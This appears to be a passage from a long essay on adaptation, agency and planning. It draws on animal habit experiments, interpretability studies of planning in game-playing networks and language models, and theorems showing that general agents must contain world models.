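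Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result. They define an agent as any function λ that takes a history h and returns probabilities for actions, and they draw no line between an agent and a policy. A "basis" is any non-empty set of agents; *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes it as a core set of fixed baseline behaviours. A learning rule σ selects one member of the basis after each history. The basis "generates" the agent λ if some learning rule reproduces it, that is, if

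- λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. So we can always describe an agent as if it were searching through a set of other behaviours and switching between them.

This is natural for the learning mouse, which switches between the members of the basis {always go right, always go left} as its count changes. But the theorem also covers the mouse with the fixed habit. Suppose one base agent goes right on odd trials and left on even ones, and the other does the opposite. Switching between them on every trial produces a mouse that always goes right. Relative to this basis, the fixed mouse never stops switching, so it meets the paper's definition of an agent that never stops learning. If we instead put the learning mouse itself into the basis, it uses the same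 base agent forever.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues use this theorem and Zadeh's remark to argue that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. An observer has to decide which changes of behaviour count before judging whether a system has adapted. Abel and colleagues regard adaptation as necessary for agency, so this choice also affects whether the system is an agent. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later work.

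### Can usefulness fix the frame?

Some frames are still better than others. Describing the fixed mouse as constantly switching between two alternating habits is absurd, because the learning rule has to keep track of the trial number just to cancel out what the base agents do. Abel and colleagues suggest that a principle for choosing frames could come from Dennett's intentional stance, his view that it is right to treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. One could then prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system. They don't develop this idea, and the mouse example gives reason to think it would only partly succeed.

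How useful a description of the learning mouse is depends on which situations someone wants to predict. An observer who assumes that the mouse always goes right will correctly predict about nine choices in ten over long episodes in the training worlds, because the cheese is usually on the right in nine worlds in ten. An observer who knows that the mouse keeps count in its memory will predict every choice. But in worlds with the cheese on the right, 80 mice in 81 always go right, so an observer who only cares about those worlds can predict nearly as well without considering the memory.

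We can say that the mouse follows one fixed rule about its count, or that it switches between two habits as its count changes. The first describes a fixed policy and the second an adaptive one, but they predict the same choices in every possible world, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Brevity doesn't help much, since both descriptions are short.

Our practical purposes can sometimes help us choose whether to call such a network fixed or adaptive. A developer can undo everything a network has learned in context by clearing its memory, but she has to train it further to change its parameters, so she has good reason to treat the parameters as the policy. Someone who uses the network for one long session cares whether it will repeat its earlier mistakes, and has equally good reason to say that it adapts, without disagreeing with the developer about any fact.

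*Adaptive Control Theory*, an early encyclopaedia article, takes much the same view of controllers. It treats adaptivity as a relation among a controller, the system it controls and a purpose assigned by the designer or observer, so every controller is adaptive in some sense. But once people agree on a point of view, they can use definite procedures to establish how adaptive a controller is.

The article divides a controller's history into tasks, each of which the controller either performs satisfactorily or doesn't. A controller is potentially adaptive to a set of tasks if, when any one of them is repeated, the controller eventually performs that task satisfactorily and keeps doing so. It is compatibly adaptive if it remains potentially adaptive to the whole set after any sequence of tasks. It is jointly adaptive if, in addition, learning one task eventually leaves it ready for all of them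 at once.

Suppose the two tasks are "cheese usually on the right" and "cheese usually on the left", and a long-run success rate of 70% is satisfactory. The mouse with the fixed habit isn't potentially adaptive to the pair. The learning mouse is compatibly adaptive because it always switches in the end, though a switch after 500 trials on the wrong side may be of little use. The article warns that a controller can take so long to find a good policy that it is worthless. The mouse with the rule "go to the lit side" never learns anything, but it is jointly adaptive, the strongest of the three labels, because it handles both tasks from the start.

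Whether we call a system adaptive also leaves many facts about it unchanged. The article compares a simple servo, which corrects the error between its position and a target, with a person tracking a moving target by hand. When someone reverses the sign of the input, the servo pushes the wrong way and starts to oscillate, but the person reverses their movements in less than half a second. Both count as adaptive if we choose the right class of policies, but the servo still fails after the reversal. This seems to me the best reason to follow Zadeh and say what a system adapts to. "Adapts to a change in where the cheese is, within three trials or so, if it has just arrived" is true of the learning mouse in any frame. We still have to decide which changes should count towards agency, and behaviour alone can't settle that.

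### From general learning to agency

Some writers on AI alignment argue that in-context learning becomes agency once it is general enough. A system for a narrow domain can rely on stored responses, or on stored ways of adjusting them. But a system that can do well in any unfamiliar environment has to come up with new responses to rules that nobody anticipated. To choose between them it needs a standard of better and worse, and a system that changes its own behaviour to do better by such a standard is pursuing a goal.

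A network playing a platform game in which jump height varies between levels can test the jump at the start and rescale its usual moves. But some levels might also have vases it mustn't break, spikes on the ceiling, or a jump button that fires a gun as well. Playing well then requires new tactics for each combination, and there are soon too many combinations to store an adjustment for each one. The argument is that training will therefore favour a network that works out its own adjustments by checking what helps.

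This argument resembles Ginsberg's objection to universal plans, and Chapman's reply about shared structure works here too. The learning mouse deals with every possible sequence of sightings by remembering one number. To show that a learner needs an inner standard, one would have to show that its environments allow no such shortcuts. That is plausible for a system that can cope with any environment, but real networks can cope with only some, and it is unclear from the argument how general a network must be to need an inner standard.

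The learning mouse also adapts without any inner standard of success. It compares two counts and never checks whether it got the cheese. If cheese became harmful, the mouse would keep pursuing it just as efficiently. Success determined which parameters were kept during training, but the trained mouse doesn't need to represent it. The prediction networks in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments are an even clearer case, because they adapt almost perfectly to each new task without acting on the world.

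The networks that chose between slot machines are better candidates. They received their rewards as inputs, had to explore to find the machine that paid more, and moved towards it, so they behaved as if they wanted reward. But even this doesn't require an inner search. For two machines that either pay out or don't, the optimal agent counts each machine's successes and failures, looks up a number for each pair of counts in a precomputed table, and plays the machine with the larger number. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that two slot machines are a narrow domain, and that stored responses were always supposed to be enough in narrow domains.

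I think the argument makes it likely that a very general learner that has to act well would evaluate possible actions by some standard, and so be goal-directed at least while working on a task. It gives much less reason to expect the goal to be the system's own or to last. The task could supply the standard, as a reward signal or a written instruction, and the system could lose it when its memory is cleared. Such a system could learn to pursue almost any goal within an episode without keeping it for the next.

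## Planning from a model, and how to tell it from habit

The learning mouse can follow the cheese from one side to the other, but it can't cope with worse ice, and it would go on pursuing cheese that had become harmful. A model-based agent can deal with all three changes as soon as it finds out about them. It has a world model, an internal representation that predicts what would follow from different actions, and it chooses in four steps:

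1. Represent the outcomes that matter, which for the mouse are getting the cheese and missing it.
2. Predict how likely each outcome is after each available action.
3. Give each outcome a value, and work out the average value of each action.
4. Choose the action with the highest average.

The planning mouse stores p for the ice, q for the position of the cheese, and the value of the cheese, which is normally 1. Suppose a reliable sign in the middle square shows the mouse any change in these numbers.

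| What the mouse knows | Value of right | Value of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9, cheese is worth −1 | −0.70 | −0.30 | left |

When the mouse learns that q is now 0.1, it goes left at once. When it learns that p has also fallen to 0.25, it returns to the right, although it has never encountered that combination of values. It can do this because it stores the two facts separately and combines them when it has to choose.

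But choosing correctly in a new combination doesn't prove that a system plans. The rule "go right if p and q are on the same side of one half, otherwise go left" gives the right answer in the first three rows. A mouse could be born with this rule, or a network could learn it in advance by amortised optimisation. The rule fails in the last row because it doesn't depend on what cheese is worth. So a tester has to change something a stored rule is unlikely to cover, then watch the system's first choices, before it can learn from new results.

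### Devaluation and contingency tests

Animal psychologists have been working to tell planning from habit in rats since around 1980. Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two explanations of why a hungry rat presses a lever for food, which go back to Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. On Thorndike's view, reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so the lever triggers the press and the rat needn't expect anything. On Tolman's view, the rat has learned that pressing leads to food, and it presses because it wants the food. Only Tolman's rat should press less as soon as it stops wanting the food, or when pressing stops producing it.

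Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the first prediction. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. In the first experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods alternated within each session. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, which gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. When they gave the rats the lever again, but no food, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

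Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, because no food arrived. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The best remaining explanation is that the rats knew which food the lever produced and combined that knowledge with the food's new value, as the mouse does in the last row of the table.

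The other test, contingency degradation, changes the effect of the action. Suppose a rat has a 20% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving pellets at the same rate in seconds when the rat doesn't press. Food still follows presses as often as before, so Thorndike's link should survive. But pressing no longer makes a difference, so a rat that knows what pressing achieves should stop. The equivalent for the mouse is ice so bad that p = 0.5, when it has a 50% chance of cheese whichever way it goes.

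This test is harder to interpret than devaluation, because the rat has to experience the new arrangement to learn about it. A rat that merely kept a running average of the rewards from pressing and from not pressing would also eventually find that the two were equal. A quick drop in pressing is therefore better evidence of a model than a slow one.

### What long practice does

Rats that pass the devaluation test after moderate training can fail it after extensive training, and go on pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Psychologists call such an action a habit. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which extra training did not always have this effect. Rats that could earn two foods by two different actions still responded to devaluation after long training. Entering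 the magazine, the compartment where the food arrives, also stayed sensitive to devaluation, even in rats whose lever pressing had become habitual. The evidence for this difference between lever pressing and magazine entry is weaker, because in the experiment shown in the paper it was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups.

If this is right, a rat can be goal-directed in one step of a sequence and habitual in the step before. A measurement of goal-directedness then applies to one action after a certain amount of practice, and it isn't obvious how to combine these measurements into one score for the rat.

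In *Actions and Habits* (1985), Dickinson argued that long training produces habits indirectly. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less and loses the evidence that food depends on pressing. Even brief training favours habits if the amount of food depends only weakly on how fast the rat presses, which is consistent with his account. López, Soto and Bura (2016) also cite conflicting evidence on whether long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation.

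In humans, the evidence is weaker still. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks. Some people trained for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine, told the participants, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. More practice didn't produce stronger habits. Thirty-three trials is very little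 compared with an everyday habit, but that objection has less force against two of the other attempts, which used Tricomi's own task and also failed.

*The evaluation of devaluation* points out that a participant in such an experiment who is full may still press for more snacks to eat them later, because a bigger total seems like a better performance, or out of boredom. The first two reasons are goals and the third isn't a habit either, but all three would be scored as habit. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence than passing it, because a system that carries on may still want the outcome, while one that stops when the outcome loses its value probably represents that outcome.

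### When each system takes over

Daw and colleagues explain why a brain might have both ways of choosing. Each estimates the same quantity, Q(s, a), the chance of eventually getting a reward after taking action a in situation s. One way is to calculate it by searching a tree of possible futures:

- Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the calculation assumes that the animal chooses the best action a′ there. At the end of each path, Q is the value of the final outcome. For the rat, pressing puts food in the magazine, and entering the magazine lets the rat eat it, which is worth 1. The calculation works backwards from the food, giving 1 for entering and then 1 for pressing. If the food becomes worthless, the next calculation gives 0 for both.

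The alternative is caching, which means storing one number for each action and recalling it when needed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this model-free. The number doesn't specify which food the lever produces, so pressing keeps its value of 1 after devaluation until the rat presses again and finds that the result is bad.

Recalling a stored value is easy, but caching learns slowly. It updates the value of each step from the stored value of the next one, so what an animal learns about the food affects the lever press only after repeated experience. Tree search immediately uses every observation, but a brain can't search every branch, so errors build up with each step. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and uses the more certain one.

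In the simulations, tree search is more certain than the cache early in training, when data are scarce. The cache eventually becomes more certain for the lever press, which is further from the food, but not for entering the magazine. With two actions and two foods, the animal has less experience of each, and tree search remains more certain for both steps. The rats show the same pattern.

The match is only qualitative, and it depends partly on the assumption that each step of search adds error. Experiments on brain damage independently support the idea of two systems. Damage to a rat's prelimbic cortex makes it insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training, while damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum keeps it sensitive even after long training. But these experiments don't show that uncertainty decides which system is in control, and Daw and colleagues acknowledge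 that evidence about how the brain would do this is limited.

On this account, habit can serve a goal better than planning does. An animal that always planned would adapt faster when the food went bad, but it could do worse in a stable world where its planning often went wrong. So an animal might score lower on a test of adaptation only because it had learned when planning isn't worth the effort.

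### The two-step task and its imitators

A devaluation test yields little data, since researchers can't keep making the same food worthless. The two-step task lets them look for planning on every trial. A participant chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the rest, and option B does the reverse. In each state the participant makes another choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

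The trials with rare transitions help distinguish planning from habit. In the mouse example, such a trial would be one where the mouse chooses right, slips to the left and finds cheese there. A mouse that caches values will tend to go right again, because going right led to cheese. A planning mouse takes the result as evidence that the cheese is usually on the left, so it becomes more likely to go left. Researchers therefore check whether a reward makes people more likely to repeat their first choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

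Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found that planning has almost no benefit in the two-step task. In their simulations, a planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also concludes from simulations that planning doesn't improve performance on the task. People who know the task's structure in advance often plan anyway, but a failure to plan is hard to interpret. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither patients with brain damage nor healthy participants showed any sign of planning on the two-step task. Yet in a harder board game, the researchers found that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage looked less far ahead.

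Akam and colleagues also studied a simpler version in which planning helps, the mouse's world with p = 0.8 and q switching between 0.8 and 0.2. The planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. But the standard analysis classified even the model-free learner as a planner. A model-free learner that already strongly prefers the better option will probably repeat it whatever happens. When it chooses that option, common transitions usually lead to reward and rare ones usually don't, so the learner seems to be responding to the combination of transition and reward. Analysts can correct for this by accounting for whether the choice was the better one.

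Two other strategies are harder to detect. One is a rule with four rows:

- cheese on the right last time: go right
- no cheese on the right last time: go left
- cheese on the left last time: go left
- no cheese on the left last time: go right

An agent can learn each row by trial and error, without predicting where its choices lead. While the better side stays the same, the last trial points to it 80% of the time, so an agent following the rule gets a reward on 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 61% of trials. Its behavior looks like planning even in the corrected analysis.

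The other strategy is to keep an estimate of which side is better and always go to that side, as the learning mouse does. The results look very similar to a planner's, and animals that train for a long time have plenty of opportunity to learn either strategy. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes its rats as planning, but the transition probabilities stayed fixed for each rat, so both strategies would have worked.

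We can tell these imitators from a planner by lowering p to 0.2 and letting the animal see that it now usually slips on the ice. A planner should reverse its choices at once. The four-row rule and the learning mouse would keep heading for the better side and usually end up on the other one.

### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for the plan itself in artificial networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, and its designers hadn't given it a world model.

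Bush and colleagues first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and another predicted whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the original route was blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before moving.

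A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the plans. They built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and the network normally chose the short one. They changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short path as places where the player would never step, and the start of the long path as the player's next move. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the player solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with around 30% for random changes of similar size. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

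This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose what to do. The evidence that it evaluates plans by their consequences is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples of routes that changed. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires some way of predicting consequences, but not an explicit world model. The network also forms plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, so if it has only learned a trick for drawing routes in Sokoban, the trick is flexible. It is called "model-free" because its designers didn't build in a model, but training can still produce something that works like one.

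Earlier evidence came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela's network on puzzles with a single best line of play. When they replaced parts of its internal activity, changes on the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on its choice of the present move. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

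Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles on which the same network fails to settle on the right move, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override its look-ahead. A purely behavioural test would miss planning that is overridden in this way.

There is similar evidence for language models on a small scale. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word. So the model chose earlier words to fit a later one. But the outcome it planned for was part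 of its own text, so this doesn't tell us whether it also predicts how its actions will affect a file or a website.

### Agents that change course after an error

Many language models now work as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and read the results. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a test of whether these agents plan. On their account, an agent that repeats the same call after an error shows model-free behaviour, while one that identifies the type of error and switches strategy shows model-based behaviour. An evaluator would insert errors into the tools' output, including errors in syntax, in meaning, and about what the tool can do, then check whether the agent responds differently to each type and revises its plan. Upreti and colleagues haven't yet run the test.

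One score they suggest is how often the agent follows a failed approach with a different one. The mouse that switches after every failure would get the top score, even though it finds the cheese only 58% of the time. The planning mouse would score zero in a stable world. It misses the cheese on 30% of trials but keeps going right, with good reason, because its model predicts that many failures. An agent may also have good reason to repeat a call that failed because a server was briefly overloaded.

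Repeating a failed call indefinitely also doesn't fit the usual meaning of "model-free". A model-free learner would lower the value it assigns to the call after each failure and eventually try another. An agent that never stops repeating the call is more like the mouse with the fixed habit.

Switching can also come from a simple instruction. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes the line "If the last action failed, change strategy" in a prompt for an agent in a simulated science game. An agent that obeys this line will switch whether or not it understands why the action failed.

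Checking whether the response suits the type of error is a better test, and the more important part of the proposal. But an agent could pass it with a learned rule that has it correct the format after a syntax error, change tools when the current one can't do the job, and reread the request when the result is about the wrong thing. A model could learn such a rule from training on many records of people fixing software. The rule uses the last result as a cue for the next action, like the four-row rule in the two-step task. Switching responses in this way therefore shows that an agent responds to errors, but not that it has predicted what its next call will do.

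A stricter test would change what the agent's actions do and tell the agent about the change before anything fails. Suppose the newest version of a report is on a laptop, and an agent has to copy it to a server. The command "sync laptop server" copies from the first machine named to the second. The evaluator then tells the agent that the command now copies from the second machine to the first, or that the newest version is now on the server. After either change alone, the agent should swap the two names. After both, the original command is correct again, just as the planning mouse returns to the right when the cheese has moved and the ice has got worse.

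An agent that treats every warning as a reason to do something different will fail when both changes happen. One that gets many unfamiliar combinations right on the first attempt is probably working out the consequences, although it may have learned in training how to handle this kind of puzzle. Researchers could check this as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban, by finding where the model represents the expected result of a command, altering that representation, and seeing whether the model chooses a different command.

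## Whether wide adaptation requires a world model

Behavioural tests for planning can cover only a limited number of situations, so some theorists have looked for a proof that any system that succeeds in enough situations must contain a model of its world. Others have doubted that such a system needs a model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings can behave intelligently without learning to represent them.

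### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is low when the outcome is predictable.

Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker claim than the one in their title. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the theorem only establishes that there is an optimal regulator whose response is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby then interpret this function as a model, because it assigns an action to each state.

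But the function can assign the same action to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Someone who wants to keep the water level in a bucket constant in any weather can turn the bucket upside down. The upturned bucket is a perfect regulator, yet it contains no information about the weather. If any deterministic policy counts as a model, then so does the mouse's habit of always going right.

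### Adapting to changes in the world

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to do well after many different changes to its world. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its score depends on that decision and on some of the variables. In the mouse's world, the variables are whether the mouse slips and where the cheese is.

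The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the score by way of the other variables. The mouse meets this condition if its chance of slipping is the same whichever way it goes.
- No single decision is best under every distribution of the variables.
- The tester knows which variables there are and how the score depends on them.
- The agent does well after every "local intervention", a change to a variable that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it. It also does well after any random mixture of such changes.

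"Doing well" means having low regret. If U is the score, π the agent's policy and π* the best policy for the changed world, the requirement after every change is

- E[U under π*] − E[U under π] ≤ δ

The proof is a procedure for extracting the network from the agent's choices. Suppose a tester who doesn't know q makes the ice so rough that the mouse never slips. On each trial, the tester lets the cheese turn up as usual with probability m, and otherwise puts it on the left. The mouse knows m but doesn't know which of the two has happened. The cheese is now on the right with probability 0.9m, so a perfect mouse goes right when 0.9m is above one half, or m is above 0.556. The tester tries many values of m, finds the point where the mouse switches, and divides one half by it to get 0.9, the value of q.

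The tester can measure p the same way, by fixing the cheese on the right and mixing ordinary ice with ice on which the mouse always slips. The mouse switches at m = 0.667, which gives p = 0.75. The tester can also measure q again on ice where the mouse always slips. If the result differed from the first measurement, the ice would be affecting the cheese, and the diagram would need an arrow from the ice to the cheese.

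The tester's estimate of q is less precise if the mouse is imperfect. If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between m = 0.5 and m = 0.611, and the estimate could be anything from 0.82 to 1.

In general, Richens and Everitt prove that a perfect agent's choices reveal the whole network upstream of the score, including variables that the agent never observes. The result holds for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a variable that changes how much the score varies but not its average. For an agent with some regret, the estimated probabilities P′ satisfy

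- |P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The tester may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an Alignment Forum post, explains the intuition. To keep its score high when someone disturbs the world, an agent has to account for how the direct causes of the score work, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

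This theorem applies to the policies an agent has after each change, however it gets them. An agent that retrained in each changed world could therefore meet the condition too, but the tester would then be extracting knowledge that the agent gained after the change. For this reason, Richens and Everitt focus on agents that know what has changed and must do well without retraining. The mouse must also know about the change but not its result. If a sign in the middle square showed the new chance that the cheese is on the right, a mouse could follow the sign without knowing q.

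The assumption that the decision doesn't affect the other variables excludes most robots, and would also exclude a mouse that wore the ice smooth by running on it. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to cases without this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, where "mediation" means the agent's actions affect its environment.

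### Adapting to new goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, in *General agents need world models*, is about an agent that faces many goals in a single world. The world has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time. The agent can always see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from. It always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

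A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the right square and then returning to the middle, or several such sequences joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

- P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves the goal)

If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time.

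To see how the extraction works, suppose the mouse can return to the middle square after each move. A tester wants to know p, the chance that moving right from the middle takes the mouse to the right-hand square.

1. The tester chooses a number of attempts N, say 10, and a threshold k.
2. The mouse gets an either-or goal. It can start by going left and then have to reach the right square on at most k of its next 10 attempts, or start by going right and then have to reach it on more than k of them.
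3. The tester watches only the mouse's opening move, and raises k from 0 until that move changes from right to left. Call the value at which it changes k*.
4. The estimate of p is (k* − ½)/N.

With p = 0.75, the mouse has a 53% chance of getting more than 7 successes, so at k = 7 it goes right first. It has only a 24% chance of getting more than 8, so at k = 8 it goes left first. The switch at k = 8 gives the tester an estimate of 7.5/10 = 0.75. A mouse with δ = 0.2 could switch at k = 7 instead, which would give an estimate of 0.65.

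For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

- |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1, so the estimate for a perfect mouse is guaranteed to be within 0.14 of the truth with ten attempts and within 0.014 with a thousand. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, p can still be estimated as precisely as from one that achieves nine tenths, provided its goals are about nine times as deep. In practice, an agent may not have to learn about rare transitions, because the error can be large compared with a very small P.

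The proof only needs the agent to handle the few goals of depth n that the tester uses, but those goals must have some depth. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is perfect at immediate goals, which it has to achieve on its next step, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. A mouse that only has to reach a particular square on its next move needs to know that going right is more likely to work than going left, but not whether the chances are 75% and 25% or 2% and 1%.

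The two theorems also differ in how much the agent has to know. Suppose a lamp lights up on the side where the cheese is. To plan for a goal that involves both the light and the cheese, the mouse only has to know that the two go together. If someone starts moving the light by hand, the mouse has to know that the cheese doesn't follow it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

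### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any useful value of δ. The procedure still worked well on average. At goal depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

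The extraction is therefore less fragile than the theorem's worst-case condition suggests. But each agent was designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it, although the extraction procedure had access only to the agent's choices. So the experiment doesn't test whether an agent without that design would acquire a model.

For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the average error of the estimates only from 0.034 to 0.031. This is probably because the procedure was recovering each agent's own model, which was slightly wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure extracts an agent's own model of the world if the agent does well relative to that model, even if it doesn't do well in the real world.

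### Agents that randomise or learn as they go

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The mouse example shows why this limit is needed. A mouse that knows nothing about the ice could toss a coin for its first move and then keep going right from the middle. Its chance of success would be one half for every k, which is at least half of the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5 it would therefore pass every test, though its choices would reveal nothing about p.

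Below that limit, randomising makes the extraction less precise but doesn't prevent it. With 1,000 attempts, p = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.019, compared with 0.014 for an agent that doesn't randomise. He also extends the theorem to worlds the agent can only partly observe, which Richens and colleagues had left open, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

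An agent can also succeed without a model by learning during the task. The tester's goals force the mouse to commit on its first move, before it has tried the ice. A mouse that didn't already know p would often choose badly, even if it could have measured p accurately within a few dozen trials. So the theorem covers what an agent has to know in advance. Many tasks allow some exploration first, and in those tasks a system like the meta-trained networks could adapt widely while knowing little about any particular world beforehand. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to do some of its learning during the task when no one can learn a good model in advance.

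### Information without a planner

Even where the theorems apply, they don't show that an agent plans. In the example with ten attempts, a mouse could pass every test with one stored number and two rules. It first goes left if k is 8 or more and right otherwise. After that, it keeps returning to the middle and going right. This policy is optimal for all of the tester's goals, so the tester would extract p = 0.75 from it. The mouse never uses the stored 8 to predict where a move will lead, though one could call it a crude record of how slippery the ice is.

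Richens and colleagues claim that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. By "world model" they mean any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities, and they argue that the policy determines one. This is a weaker claim than that the agent consults an internal representation. It is also compatible with much of what Brooks said, since an outsider could, given enough time, calculate a world model from a robot's behaviour even if the robot had no explicit representation of its surroundings.

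*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an environment's dynamics, among other things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. If every competent policy contains a world model in this sense, having one doesn't distinguish a mouse that plans from a mouse with well-chosen habits.

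The theorems still show that a system can't reliably achieve deep goals at the first attempt if its policy carries no information about how its world works. That information has to come from evolution, training or a designer. Because a network's internal activity determines its policy, the information must be somewhere in the network, so researchers have reason to look for it there, as they did with the Sokoban player's plans.

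Having a world model doesn't guarantee wide adaptation. An agent may have an excellent model but plan badly with it, so it fails at many goals and its choices reveal little about the model. Examining the agent's internals might uncover a model that the behavioural procedure misses.

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) go further than Richens and colleagues by counting a system as an agent only if it can build a world model and plan with it. They cite both theorems in support, and they answer the objection about lookup tables with the example of someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. A table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals, so the person has to represent general facts instead, such as that rain makes walking worse.

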